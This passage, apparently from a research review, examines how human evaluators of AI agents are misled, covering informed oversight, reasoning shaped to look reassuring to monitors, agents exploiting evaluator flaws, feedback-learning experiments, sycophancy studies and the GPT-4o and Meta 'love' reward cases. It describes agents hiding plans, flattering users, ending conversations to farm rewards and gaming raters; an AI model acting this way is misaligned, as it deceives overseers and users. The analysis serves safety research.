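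The same problem arises in software, where a patch may work perfectly and still be unusable because the agent copied it from another company's private code. A contractor can't tell this even after reading every line. This differs from the partial records in the formal models, where the rater failed to see something the agent did, because here the rater may see the whole product and still not know where it came from.

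The fact is easy to recover if the agent looked up paintings in an external memory, because the overseer can check which ones. If training has stored the paintings in the agent's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), the overseer needs some way to find them there, and Christiano left open whether a general way exists.

Christiano also suggested paying the agent to explain itself. The agent would choose an action a and an explanation x together, to maximise

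overseer's evaluation of a, given x + informativeness of x

Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this incentive fails when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. Suppose the copied patch scores 9 with a vague explanation and 2 if the agent admits the copying, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 5. A slower, original repair scores 3 and can also earn the bonus. The totals are 9 for copying with a vague explanation, 7 for copying with a full one and 8 for the original repair, so the agent copies and explains vaguely. Doubling the bonus would make the original repair best. But a large bonus also favours whatever is easiest to explain, and some good repairs are hard to explain. The developers also have to measure how informative an explanation is without knowing what the agent has left out.

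Christiano hoped that an overseer who was smarter than the agent, and could watch it think, would notice if the agent was preparing an attack. A reader replied that an attack might arise without preparation. If a line of thought about an unrelated subject happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer, training will strengthen that line of thought. The agent never has to consider the overseer, so a search of its reasoning would find no intention to deceive.

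This reply implies a limit on what judging motives can achieve. Asking whether the agent meant to cheat could catch the agent that hid the duplicate charges on purpose, but not one that had drifted into a style of patch the contractor overrates, as with the long, confident explanations described earlier. One suggested defence is for the overseer to inspect all the agent's past versions, find where the score began to rise for a bad reason, and resume training from just before that point. This defence examines how the agent's habits developed rather than its intentions, and it still needs an overseer who can recognise a bad reason.

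### Reasoning written for an evaluator

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives evaluators something like a record of the agent's thoughts. Scoring this reasoning seems a natural response to both arguments so far. The case against doing so is that training can shape the reasoning like any other text the agent produces. If an agent loses points for writing down a plan to hide the charges, it can raise its score by no longer hiding charges or by no longer writing down the plan. The score rewards both equally, so penalizing visible bad reasoning has the same ambiguity that Byrnes finds in penalizing visible bad conduct.

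*Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering. During reinforcement learning, an AI judge that had the rules scored the answers without seeing the models' reasoning. OpenAI said it hid the reasoning to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning. Anthropic takes a similar precaution after training by hiding the agent's own messages from its classifier.

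Hiding the reasoning from the evaluator has two drawbacks. The score then depends only on the answer, so the argument about getting caught applies in full. Hiding the reasoning also protects it only from direct training pressure. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give reassuring answers may also make its reasoning sound reassuring.

Developers can reduce the first problem by reading the reasoning without scoring it. If the programmer finds signs of trouble, she could change the tests or the instructions instead of deducting points. Byrnes likewise treats honeypots as a check on training, not as the main way to shape what the agent wants. Some pressure to produce good-looking reasoning remains, because a company that abandons every version whose reasoning looks bad will end up with one whose reasoning looks good. But a company makes such choices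 far less often than training adjusts the agent, so the agent has fewer chances to adapt. Experiments can separately measure how much seeing the reasoning improves a judge's accuracy.

### Approval that responds to thoughts

Byrnes would look for a solution in a reward that depends on the agent's thoughts, modeled on human pride. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) proposes that the brain contains a mechanism called Approval Reward, which makes us feel good when someone we care about is paying attention to us and seems pleased. Later, we also feel good when that person is absent and we only imagine that they would be pleased. For example, someone saving for a car feels proud on the first day, months before they have the car.

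Byrnes describes three ways that wanting something can have consequences. The person may act on the desire and get the thing, other people may detect the desire and react to it, or the person's own reward system may respond to the desire directly. Approval Reward is supposed to work in the third way. An evaluator who reads an agent's written reasoning is an example of the second, and an agent that knows about such a reader has a reason to control what it shows. That reason is absent in the third case, which involves no outside reader.

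Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. The robot would come to want someone to notice it following them, whereas a person with Approval Reward can take pride in following a rule even when nobody will ever know.

*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) applies the idea to deception, using Christiano's proposal for agents that do only what their supervisor would approve of. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, and Hugh would be pleased once the trick had worked. But Alex judges the plan now, by imagining what Hugh would think of it. The imagined Hugh is appalled, so the plan loses its appeal before Alex tries it. The same reasoning protects an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function. Such an agent gives a low score to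 a plan to brainwash its supervisor, because the supervisor who judges the plan hasn't been brainwashed yet.

Byrnes names two problems that this leaves unsolved for AI. First, no person could review the millions of plans an agent considers, so the agent would have to use a learned imitation of its supervisor, which may be wrong. Second, the imitation would share the supervisor's ignorance. If the agent thinks of trying a physical process that its supervisor has never heard of, the imagined supervisor has no basis for an opinion. One commenter suggested rewarding the agent for explanations that the simulated supervisor can follow, but this brings back the difficulty Saunders found with rewarding explanations. Another asked what would correct the imagined supervisor if it drifted away from what is actually good. In the same way, Alex can keep admiring an imaginary Hugh who no longer resembles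 the real one.

People also disagree about whether an agent could fool such a reward. A reader of the 2025 argument objected that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" applies just as well to an imperfect reward on thoughts, since the agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and noted that the pessimistic argument already applies to some rewards that depend on thoughts, such as curiosity.

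Some evidence of this weakness comes from people. A commenter on the later post reported deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character they chose. The commenter reported then feeling proud of selfish acts, which they had almost never felt before, and no longer reacting to the deaths of loved ones. This is one person's account of their own mind, but it describes someone manipulating an internal evaluator without deceiving other people. An AI system that can edit itself might be able to make such a change more easily.

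Even when Approval Reward works, it has unattractive effects, which Byrnes says include credit-seeking, blame-avoidance and status-seeking. The brain mechanism is a hypothesis, and Byrnes strongly doubts that a version of it would work in advanced AI. Nobody yet knows how to write it as a reward function, and an AI system wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human society. Language models show some of the same behaviour, presumably because they learned from human writing, but researchers disagree about whether it will last as models become more capable.

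### Agents that seek high evaluations

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker raised an objection in 2022 that applies whether or not the evaluator is engaged. They argue that an agent whose goal is a high evaluation will look for anything that produces one, including the evaluator's mistakes. They compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One comes to value hard work and good behaviour, while the other comes to value plans that his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. The two act alike while they are young. As the second child learns more about how his mother judges, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unwittingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve time near the teacher, so he starts working less and visiting the gym more.

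The mother is engaged in nearly every way an evaluator can be. She has a stake in how the child turns out, cares about his motives, and knows him well. None of this protects her, and the crush is a weakness that a stranger marking his schoolwork wouldn't have.

Decision theorists call the underlying statistical problem the optimizer's curse. Suppose a set of plans are all equally good, and the evaluator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The plan with the highest score is then the one with the most favorable error. With ten plans, the top score overstates the plan's worth by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and with a thousand plans by about 3.2. The harder the agent searches, the more its choice reflects the evaluator's errors. Real evaluators can also make far larger errors than a bell curve predicts, and a very capable agent might find a meaningless string of symbols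 that gets an extremely high score.

One reply is that the evaluator can improve along with the agent, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker doubt that judging is still easier when the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to mislead it. They see no reason why a human-level evaluator would be safe against a human-level agent, or why making both smarter would help.

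In another reply, a commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post proposed that the evaluator estimate its own uncertainty and subtract a large multiple of it, perhaps five standard deviations, from every score. Unfamiliar plans would then score badly until the agent had found a safe way to test them, so the rule wouldn't permanently exclude new ideas. This penalty helps as long as the uncertainty estimates are sound. If they are badly wrong for some plans, a wide enough search will find plans that the evaluator scores wrongly but with low estimated uncertainty.

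Turner and Baker's objection applies only to agents whose own goal is a high evaluation. They accept using evaluations to train an agent that cares about the work itself. Whether the objection applies therefore depends on which kind of agent training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motivations resembling reward-seeking are starting to appear, so developers can't assume that an agent trained on evaluations will be indifferent to them.

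Alex's imagined Hugh is a harder case because Alex does consult an evaluator before acting. A person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun also consults an internal evaluator, but Turner and Baker don't count that as exploiting it. The danger comes from searching a vast range of plans for the one that scores highest. An agent that drops the plans its imagined supervisor would reject and then carries out an ordinary remaining plan does little to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. If it instead searches for the plan that would most please the imagined supervisor, it may find one that the real supervisor would reject.

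## Experiments on people who train and rate

Experiments by psychologists and computer scientists on how people give feedback point to two main kinds of engagement. People who train a learner expect more of it as it improves, and the learner can learn from this change if it interprets the feedback correctly. People who rate advice about their own conduct prefer advice that takes their side, which is much harder for a learner to correct for.

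### One detour, praised and punished

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50. The slider's labels included a mild electric shock and scolding at one end, and praise and treats at the other.

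The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance, so the feedback had no effect on it. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved that way on its first two walks. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog made a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk every dog made the detour, so all three groups saw the same first step. The table gives their feedback on that step.

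| Dog's first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the detour when the dog had previously walked through the green squares and to punish it otherwise. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but not why one group rewarded and the others punished the same step at the same point in the session.

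The responses varied widely, with a standard deviation above 20 points in every group, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. The averages also don't fit a rule of scoring only the change. Under that rule, a dog that repeated its usual detour should have scored about zero, and a good dog that got worse should have scored lowest. The unchanged dog scored lowest instead, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. People seem to have based their scores on both the change and a judgement that the detour was wrong.

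### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with a standard quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start, which is the average of Q over the actions it might take. The advantage is Q(s, a) minus V(s), or how much better the action is than the agent's typical choice.

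Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. An untrained dog takes the green route 90% of the time and the detour 10% of the time, so V is 0.6 and the detour has an advantage of 5.4. Later the dog takes the detour 20% of the time and the shortest route 80% of the time. V is now 9.2, so the detour has an advantage of −3.2, even though the trainer's opinion of each route hasn't changed. When the dog always takes the shortest route, V is 10 and that route has an advantage of zero, so the trainer can stop giving feedback.

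This model led to a learning algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each action it adjusts the policy in proportion to

f · ∇ log π(a)

where f is the trainer's feedback. Decoupled approval uses the same kind of update, and the same cancellation makes adaptation harmless here. V(s) doesn't depend on which action the dog takes, so subtracting it from every score leaves the average update unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, whether trainers report the advantage or Q itself. Trainers don't have to adapt, but this learner can cope if they do.

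An older algorithm, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's policy. It learns to predict what feedback the trainer would give each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It can therefore go wrong when a trainer praises less as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed an example with a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many quick rewards for staying near the ball, which added up to a large score, and then taught it to approach the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

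TAMER used the small reward to update its estimate of the value of staying, and the estimate fell below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

In a broader test on the robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of them. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the strategies that COACH was built to exploit, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare with either algorithm. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, conclude more cautiously that how well an algorithm works depends on whether the feedback matches its assumptions, and that the feedback varies with the task, the trainer and the trainer's instructions.

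### Praise as a message

When parents give a toddler candy for using the toilet, they could want the child to conclude that using the toilet is right, or that it is a good way to get candy. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which of these two lessons people intend when they teach.

The two aims call for different feedback if the learner can repeat a step. In their task, a virtual dog has to follow a four-step path to a house without entering the garden. Suppose the trainer gives 1 point for each step forward and takes away half a point for each step back. Going straight home earns 4 points and ends the session. But a dog that steps back and then forward again returns to where it was with an extra half point, and it can keep doing this. A learner that treats praise as a sign that the step was right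 goes into the house, while one that maximizes total praise keeps going back and forth, because it can't earn more points once the session ends.

A trainer who meant the praise as an incentive would avoid creating such loops, for example by praising only the final step. In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate steps, each by a different dog, and 36 of them created at least one loop that a praise-seeking dog could exploit. The researchers had also asked how a dog would weigh particular mixtures of scolding and praise, so this count doesn't rely on their own guess about how many scoldings cancel a treat. In a follow-up, some participants could give only physical rewards and punishments and others only verbal ones. The results hardly differed, with 36 of 40 people creating loops in one group and 35 of 40 in the other.

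However, people didn't all use praise and punishment in the same way. Fifteen of the 39 mostly praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A learner that took their praise to mean "right step" would mistake some wrong steps for right ones.

Other participants trained one dog that improved over several simulated days, regardless of the feedback they gave. Participants praised the dog less as it improved, but they didn't stop. After seven days of perfect performance, the first step along the path still received about 0.43 on a scale where 1 was a few treats, whereas the advantage model predicts zero for a step the dog always takes. People's feedback seems to lie between a comparison with the learner's usual behaviour and a fixed label for a correct action.

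Such feedback also depends on people knowing how good the learner is. In one version of this experiment, people's ratings of the dog's ability correlated on average 0.95 with its true ability, but their ratings of its day-to-day improvement correlated only 0.44 with the true changes. This suggests that people could give fairly accurate feedback relative to an agent's current level, but would be less reliable if asked to reward its latest progress. The dog's task had only nine squares, though, and judging a coding agent's ability is much harder.

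In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained learners that did respond to feedback. Some of these learners tried to maximise praise, while others used it to infer what the trainer wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but had much more success getting the second kind into the house. The praise-maximisers often walked up and down collecting rewards. Their trainers didn't respond by praising less, even though they had been told that their bonus depended on how the dog performed alone. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy learning to cross a living room without dirtying the carpet.

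People may think of punishment in the same way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020) found in *Punishment* that people expect punishment that conveys a message at no cost to the offender to work as well as punishment that imposes a cost.

If a dog can collect feedback by walking in circles, the feedback is manipulable, even though the dog hasn't deceived or influenced its trainer. The problem is treating the trainer's messages as points to collect. Rewarding improvement could create a similar loop over a longer period if an agent repeatedly got worse and then recovered.

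### From praise to comparisons and comments

TAMER and COACH belong to a period when people trained simple agents one action at a time. Most developers of language models have since turned to comparisons, which deal with rising standards in a different way. A rater who compares two answers to the same request holds both to the same expectation, so it drops out:

A(s, a₁) − A(s, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

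A programmer who has come to expect more from her agent may be disappointed by both patches but still choose the better one, and the comparison won't record her disappointment.

Some recent systems still collect feedback on single actions, and they interpret it in several ways. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise, a 2013 algorithm that treats feedback as votes on whether an action is right. Let C be the chance that a vote is correct and Δ the number of favourable votes minus unfavourable ones. The learner's confidence that the action is right is then

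C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, three favourable votes for the detour give a confidence of about 98%. If the trainer later criticises the detour three times because the dog can now do better, Δ returns to zero and confidence falls to 50%. The learner therefore treats the feedback as contradictory, even though the trainer has been consistent.

It can be hard to tell whether a trainer has raised the standard or is just inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected live scores from 50 people watching agents play three games, and found that almost identical behaviour got very different scores at different times. It treats this as inconsistency and converts the scores into preferences before learning from them. Changing expectations could explain part of the variation, but the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish that from boredom or accidental hand movements.

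The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* accepts that live human feedback is better represented as an advantage than as an ordinary reward, but cautions that this may not be true of other signals that depend on a learner's current behaviour.

Language models can also receive feedback in words. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), an AI judge gives a model's draft a score and a written comment, and the model writes a second version after reading the comment. Training uses both versions so that the model learns to do better even without comments. An evaluator who writes "better than last week, but refunds still fail" describes the agent's progress separately from the quality of the patch, so the learner doesn't have to work out which of the two a number refers to.

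### People rating advice about their own conflicts

The dog trainers had little personal interest in which route the dog took. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people with a more obvious stake in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat. In half of the conditions, the model was sycophantic and endorsed the participant's actions, and in the other half it disapproved of them. The sycophantic model endorsed people about as often as leading commercial systems do. Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the responses, how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example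 by apologising.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone in a dispute and read a single reply. Cheng and colleagues took the disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that this person was in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. The table shows the estimated effect, on seven-point scales, of getting sycophantic replies instead of disapproving ones.

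| | Imagined dispute, varied tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In all three experiments, people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Training a model on these quality ratings would push it towards the replies with the worse effects. Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already done this, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o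 in 2025.

Neither a colder tone nor an AI label reduced the replies' effect on people's judgements of themselves, although participants rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and people who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected. Distrusting an agent therefore doesn't necessarily protect an evaluator from its influence, and believing that it is disinterested may make the evaluator easier to influence.

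These experiments measured intentions, so they don't show that real relationships suffered. Nobody else judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, since the forum's verdict provides an outside standard. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap in rated quality could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for praise.

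The gap was no smaller when people read a single reply than when they chatted for eight rounds, so it doesn't seem to require conversation. But every participant was a party to the dispute or imagined being one. Without ratings of the same replies from outsiders, the experiments can't show how much of the preference came from having a stake.

### Why a stake is harder to correct than a rising standard

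Suppose a rater scores each reply as follows, where b(a) is a bonus for taking the rater's side:

score(a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) + b(a)

Suppose a candid reply is worth 7, a flattering one 6, and the model's usual reply 5, and flattery earns a bonus of 2. If a reply's score is its worth minus V(s), the worth of the usual reply, plus any bonus, the candid reply scores 2 and the flattering one 3. If the model improves until its usual reply is worth 6, the scores fall to 1 and 2, but the flattering reply still scores one point higher. Subtracting V(s) lowers both scores equally, so it has no effect on a comparison between them or on the average update in COACH. The bonus affects both because it applies to only one of the replies, as it does with the self-aggrandizing actions that defeat decoupled approval.

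Collecting more ratings wouldn't help either if most raters give the same kind of bonus. To correct for the bonus, developers would need an independent estimate of b(a), which they could get by asking outsiders to rate some of the same replies. But outsiders may know less about the conflict, so part of the difference between the two sets of ratings could reflect knowledge rather than favouritism.

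Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, compared people judging themselves with people judging others, though the participants judged wrongdoing rather than advice. They ran three preregistered studies with 1,259 people in total. In the first, 391 people imagined that they, or someone else, had chosen an "Assertive" driving mode for a self-driving car, which then hit a pedestrian. People rated themselves −32.6 on average and the other person −36.0, on a scale from −50 to 50.

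The second study, with 587 people, produced larger differences, but in both directions. In the relevant cases, someone asked an AI adviser about splitting $10 with a stranger and then kept $8. If the adviser had called this split ethical, participants judged themselves less harshly than another person (−11.6 against −20.8). If it had called the split unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2 against −12.9).

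The remaining 281 people judged only others, of their own gender or another. They were about seven points more lenient towards their own gender when the adviser had approved the selfish split, but not when the person had decided without an adviser. In these studies, identifying with the wrongdoer didn't always lead to leniency, and people seem to have been more lenient when the AI gave them an excuse.

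The programmer may be in a similar position when she scores a patch she helped design. If the agent praised her suggestion at the time, she can tell herself that it seemed reasonable to both of them. An agent could learn to provide such excuses. A clear standard stated before her verdict might make her stricter, as the adviser's disapproval apparently did, but that idea rests on one unexpected result in one scenario.

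The programmer's stake could also make her judge the agent too harshly. In the self-driving study, people who imagined themselves as the owner attributed more awareness and agency to the car than people who judged someone else did. Dong and Bocian interpret this as a way of shifting responsibility to the car. If the programmer shifted blame in the same way, she might mark the patch down for a mistake that was partly hers. The participants had only imagined their misdeeds and had no money at risk, so developers can't infer from these studies how large either distortion would be.

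## Evidence from preference datasets and deployed chatbots

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, in which people obviously want to hear that they were right. Most requests to a chatbot are less personal, so the ratings that developers collect for training may contain much less favouritism. Some of those ratings come from users judging answers to their own questions and others from people judging on a user's behalf, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups.

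### How often raters prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured raters' preference for agreement in three datasets:

- In Chatbot Arena, users of an open website vote for one of two answers, which usually come from different models.
- In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.
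- In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, for a project on how people's values differ.

The Arena voters judged interactions they had taken part in, and some probably had a stake in the answer. The crowdworkers played the part of a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the Community Alignment annotators may have thought more explicitly about values.

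The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept about 42,000 in which the user had made some claim. An AI judge then placed each answer on a scale from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit validation. The agreeability margin is

P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

If raters ignored agreement, and agreeable answers were no better or worse in other ways, the margin would be close to zero.

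| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Excluding ties, which pull the margin towards zero, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points. The lead is small, but an agent could gain it on any request where it has to choose between agreeing and disagreeing.

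In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters preferred agreement by a margin of more than 14% when the factual claim was valid, and agreeing with a valid claim isn't a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the common explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They also found that raters preferred answers that failed to challenge a claim in need of correction by only 2.3% in HH-RLHF, 2.0% in Chatbot Arena and 0.1% in Community Alignment.

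Those margins are small partly because, in at least 80% of comparisons, either both answers had this fault or neither did. The table below, calculated from the published figures, shows how often raters preferred the faulty answer when only one had the fault. It covers wrongful agreement and the opposite fault, a strong challenge to a valid claim.

| Dataset | Preferred the answer that wrongly agreed | Preferred the answer that wrongly disagreed |
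|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

On average, all three groups penalised wrongful disagreement but not wrongful agreement. If an agent trained on these choices can't tell whether a user is right, its safest policy is to agree, because agreeing avoids a penalty when the user is right and incurs none when the user is wrong. Sycophancy could therefore develop even if raters don't generally like flattery. The two kinds of faulty answer may also have differed in other ways, though. In Chatbot Arena, for example, wrongful disagreement might often come from a weaker model whose answer was worse throughout.

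The groups differed most on moral claims that the judge considered invalid. Here the margin in favor of validation was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. Real users strongly preferred validation, while crowdworkers imagining themselves as users hardly did. A personal stake could produce this pattern, but so could several other differences between the datasets.

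### Other differences between the datasets

The datasets differ in their requests, answers and instructions to raters. About 37% of the Community Alignment examples include a claim about the user's character or abilities, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena also has the largest share of users who signal that they don't want to hear disagreement. Such users tend to produce larger margins in the other datasets too, so the Arena result may partly reflect who uses the site.

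The order of the datasets changes in cases where a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement. The margin was then −3.5% in Chatbot Arena, +4.1% in Community Alignment and +6.7% in HH-RLHF. The real users, in Chatbot Arena, were the only group that leaned towards being challenged, so taking part in a conversation evidently doesn't always make people prefer agreement.

Some of these figures may also be largely due to chance. The smallest categories that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report have only about 100 comparisons, so chance alone could move their margins by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The overall result is more secure, because two other AI judges also found a positive margin in every dataset, with the smallest in Community Alignment. But any two judges' verdicts on which answer was more agreeable, if either, matched only 54% to 61% of the time. Language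 doesn't explain the low Community Alignment figure, since the dataset's English-language examples had a margin of just +0.7%.

As in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, isolating the effect of the rater's position would require outsiders to rate the same answers under the same instructions. Researchers would also need to train models on both sets of judgements to find out how much the difference matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the raters' choices, although they ran separate training experiments in which an AI judge supplied the reward.

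### Why developers ask users

The programmer whose shop double-charges customers knows what she wanted from the patch, while the contractor has to infer it from her request. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for chatbots in general. Expert annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and their priorities may not match those of millions of users with different goals.

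Outsiders may also have no real opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had never thought about, then answered differently when asked again. In their analysis of harmfulness ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Even consistent annotators may take "helpful" to mean different things, such as informative, emotionally supportive or practical, whereas a user knows which of these they were looking for.

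The Chatbot Arena votes give this argument some support. Users chose the wrongly agreeing answer 55% of the time and rejected the wrongly disagreeing one 74% of the time. If they simply disliked contradiction, the two rates should have been about the same, so the gap suggests that users can often tell when they are right. The comparison is imperfect because the judge counted only strong challenges as wrongful disagreement, and people may dislike those more than milder ones.

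Users are also plentiful, and their feedback covers the requests people actually make. But they can judge a response only by what they notice in it. A user who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, and one who asks for advice on a plan with a hidden flaw may not discover the flaw until long after rating the advice.

### Training on "love" reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta tested what happens when users' reactions become part of the reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold down a message to add a heart, called a Love Reaction, but they do this for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because it was associated with users coming back. When the share of a new user's first-day messages that received a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with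 5% for a thumbs-up.

They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. A message without one counted as a negative example, even though most satisfied users presumably never add a heart. Even so, across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The "love" reward had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

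| Weight on "love" reward | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Even the larger gain is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, though it is far too large to be due to chance. The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Responses became more cheerful but hardly changed in length.

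People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The heart may have been for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the final message, so the agent could raise its score by ending conversations early. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, which said hello, said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

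The reward model also tended to penalise proper refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues conclude that developers should combine such a reward with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, and Han and colleagues started from the premise that such annotators may not represent users. Some of the fall could therefore reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users. But a chatbot that says goodbye to someone who has just arrived is unhelpful by either group's standards.

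### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already encountered a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

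OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, the candid reply still wins by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points. Any other change that adds more than 0.1 points to the flattering reply will make it win instead. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem. These numbers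 are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

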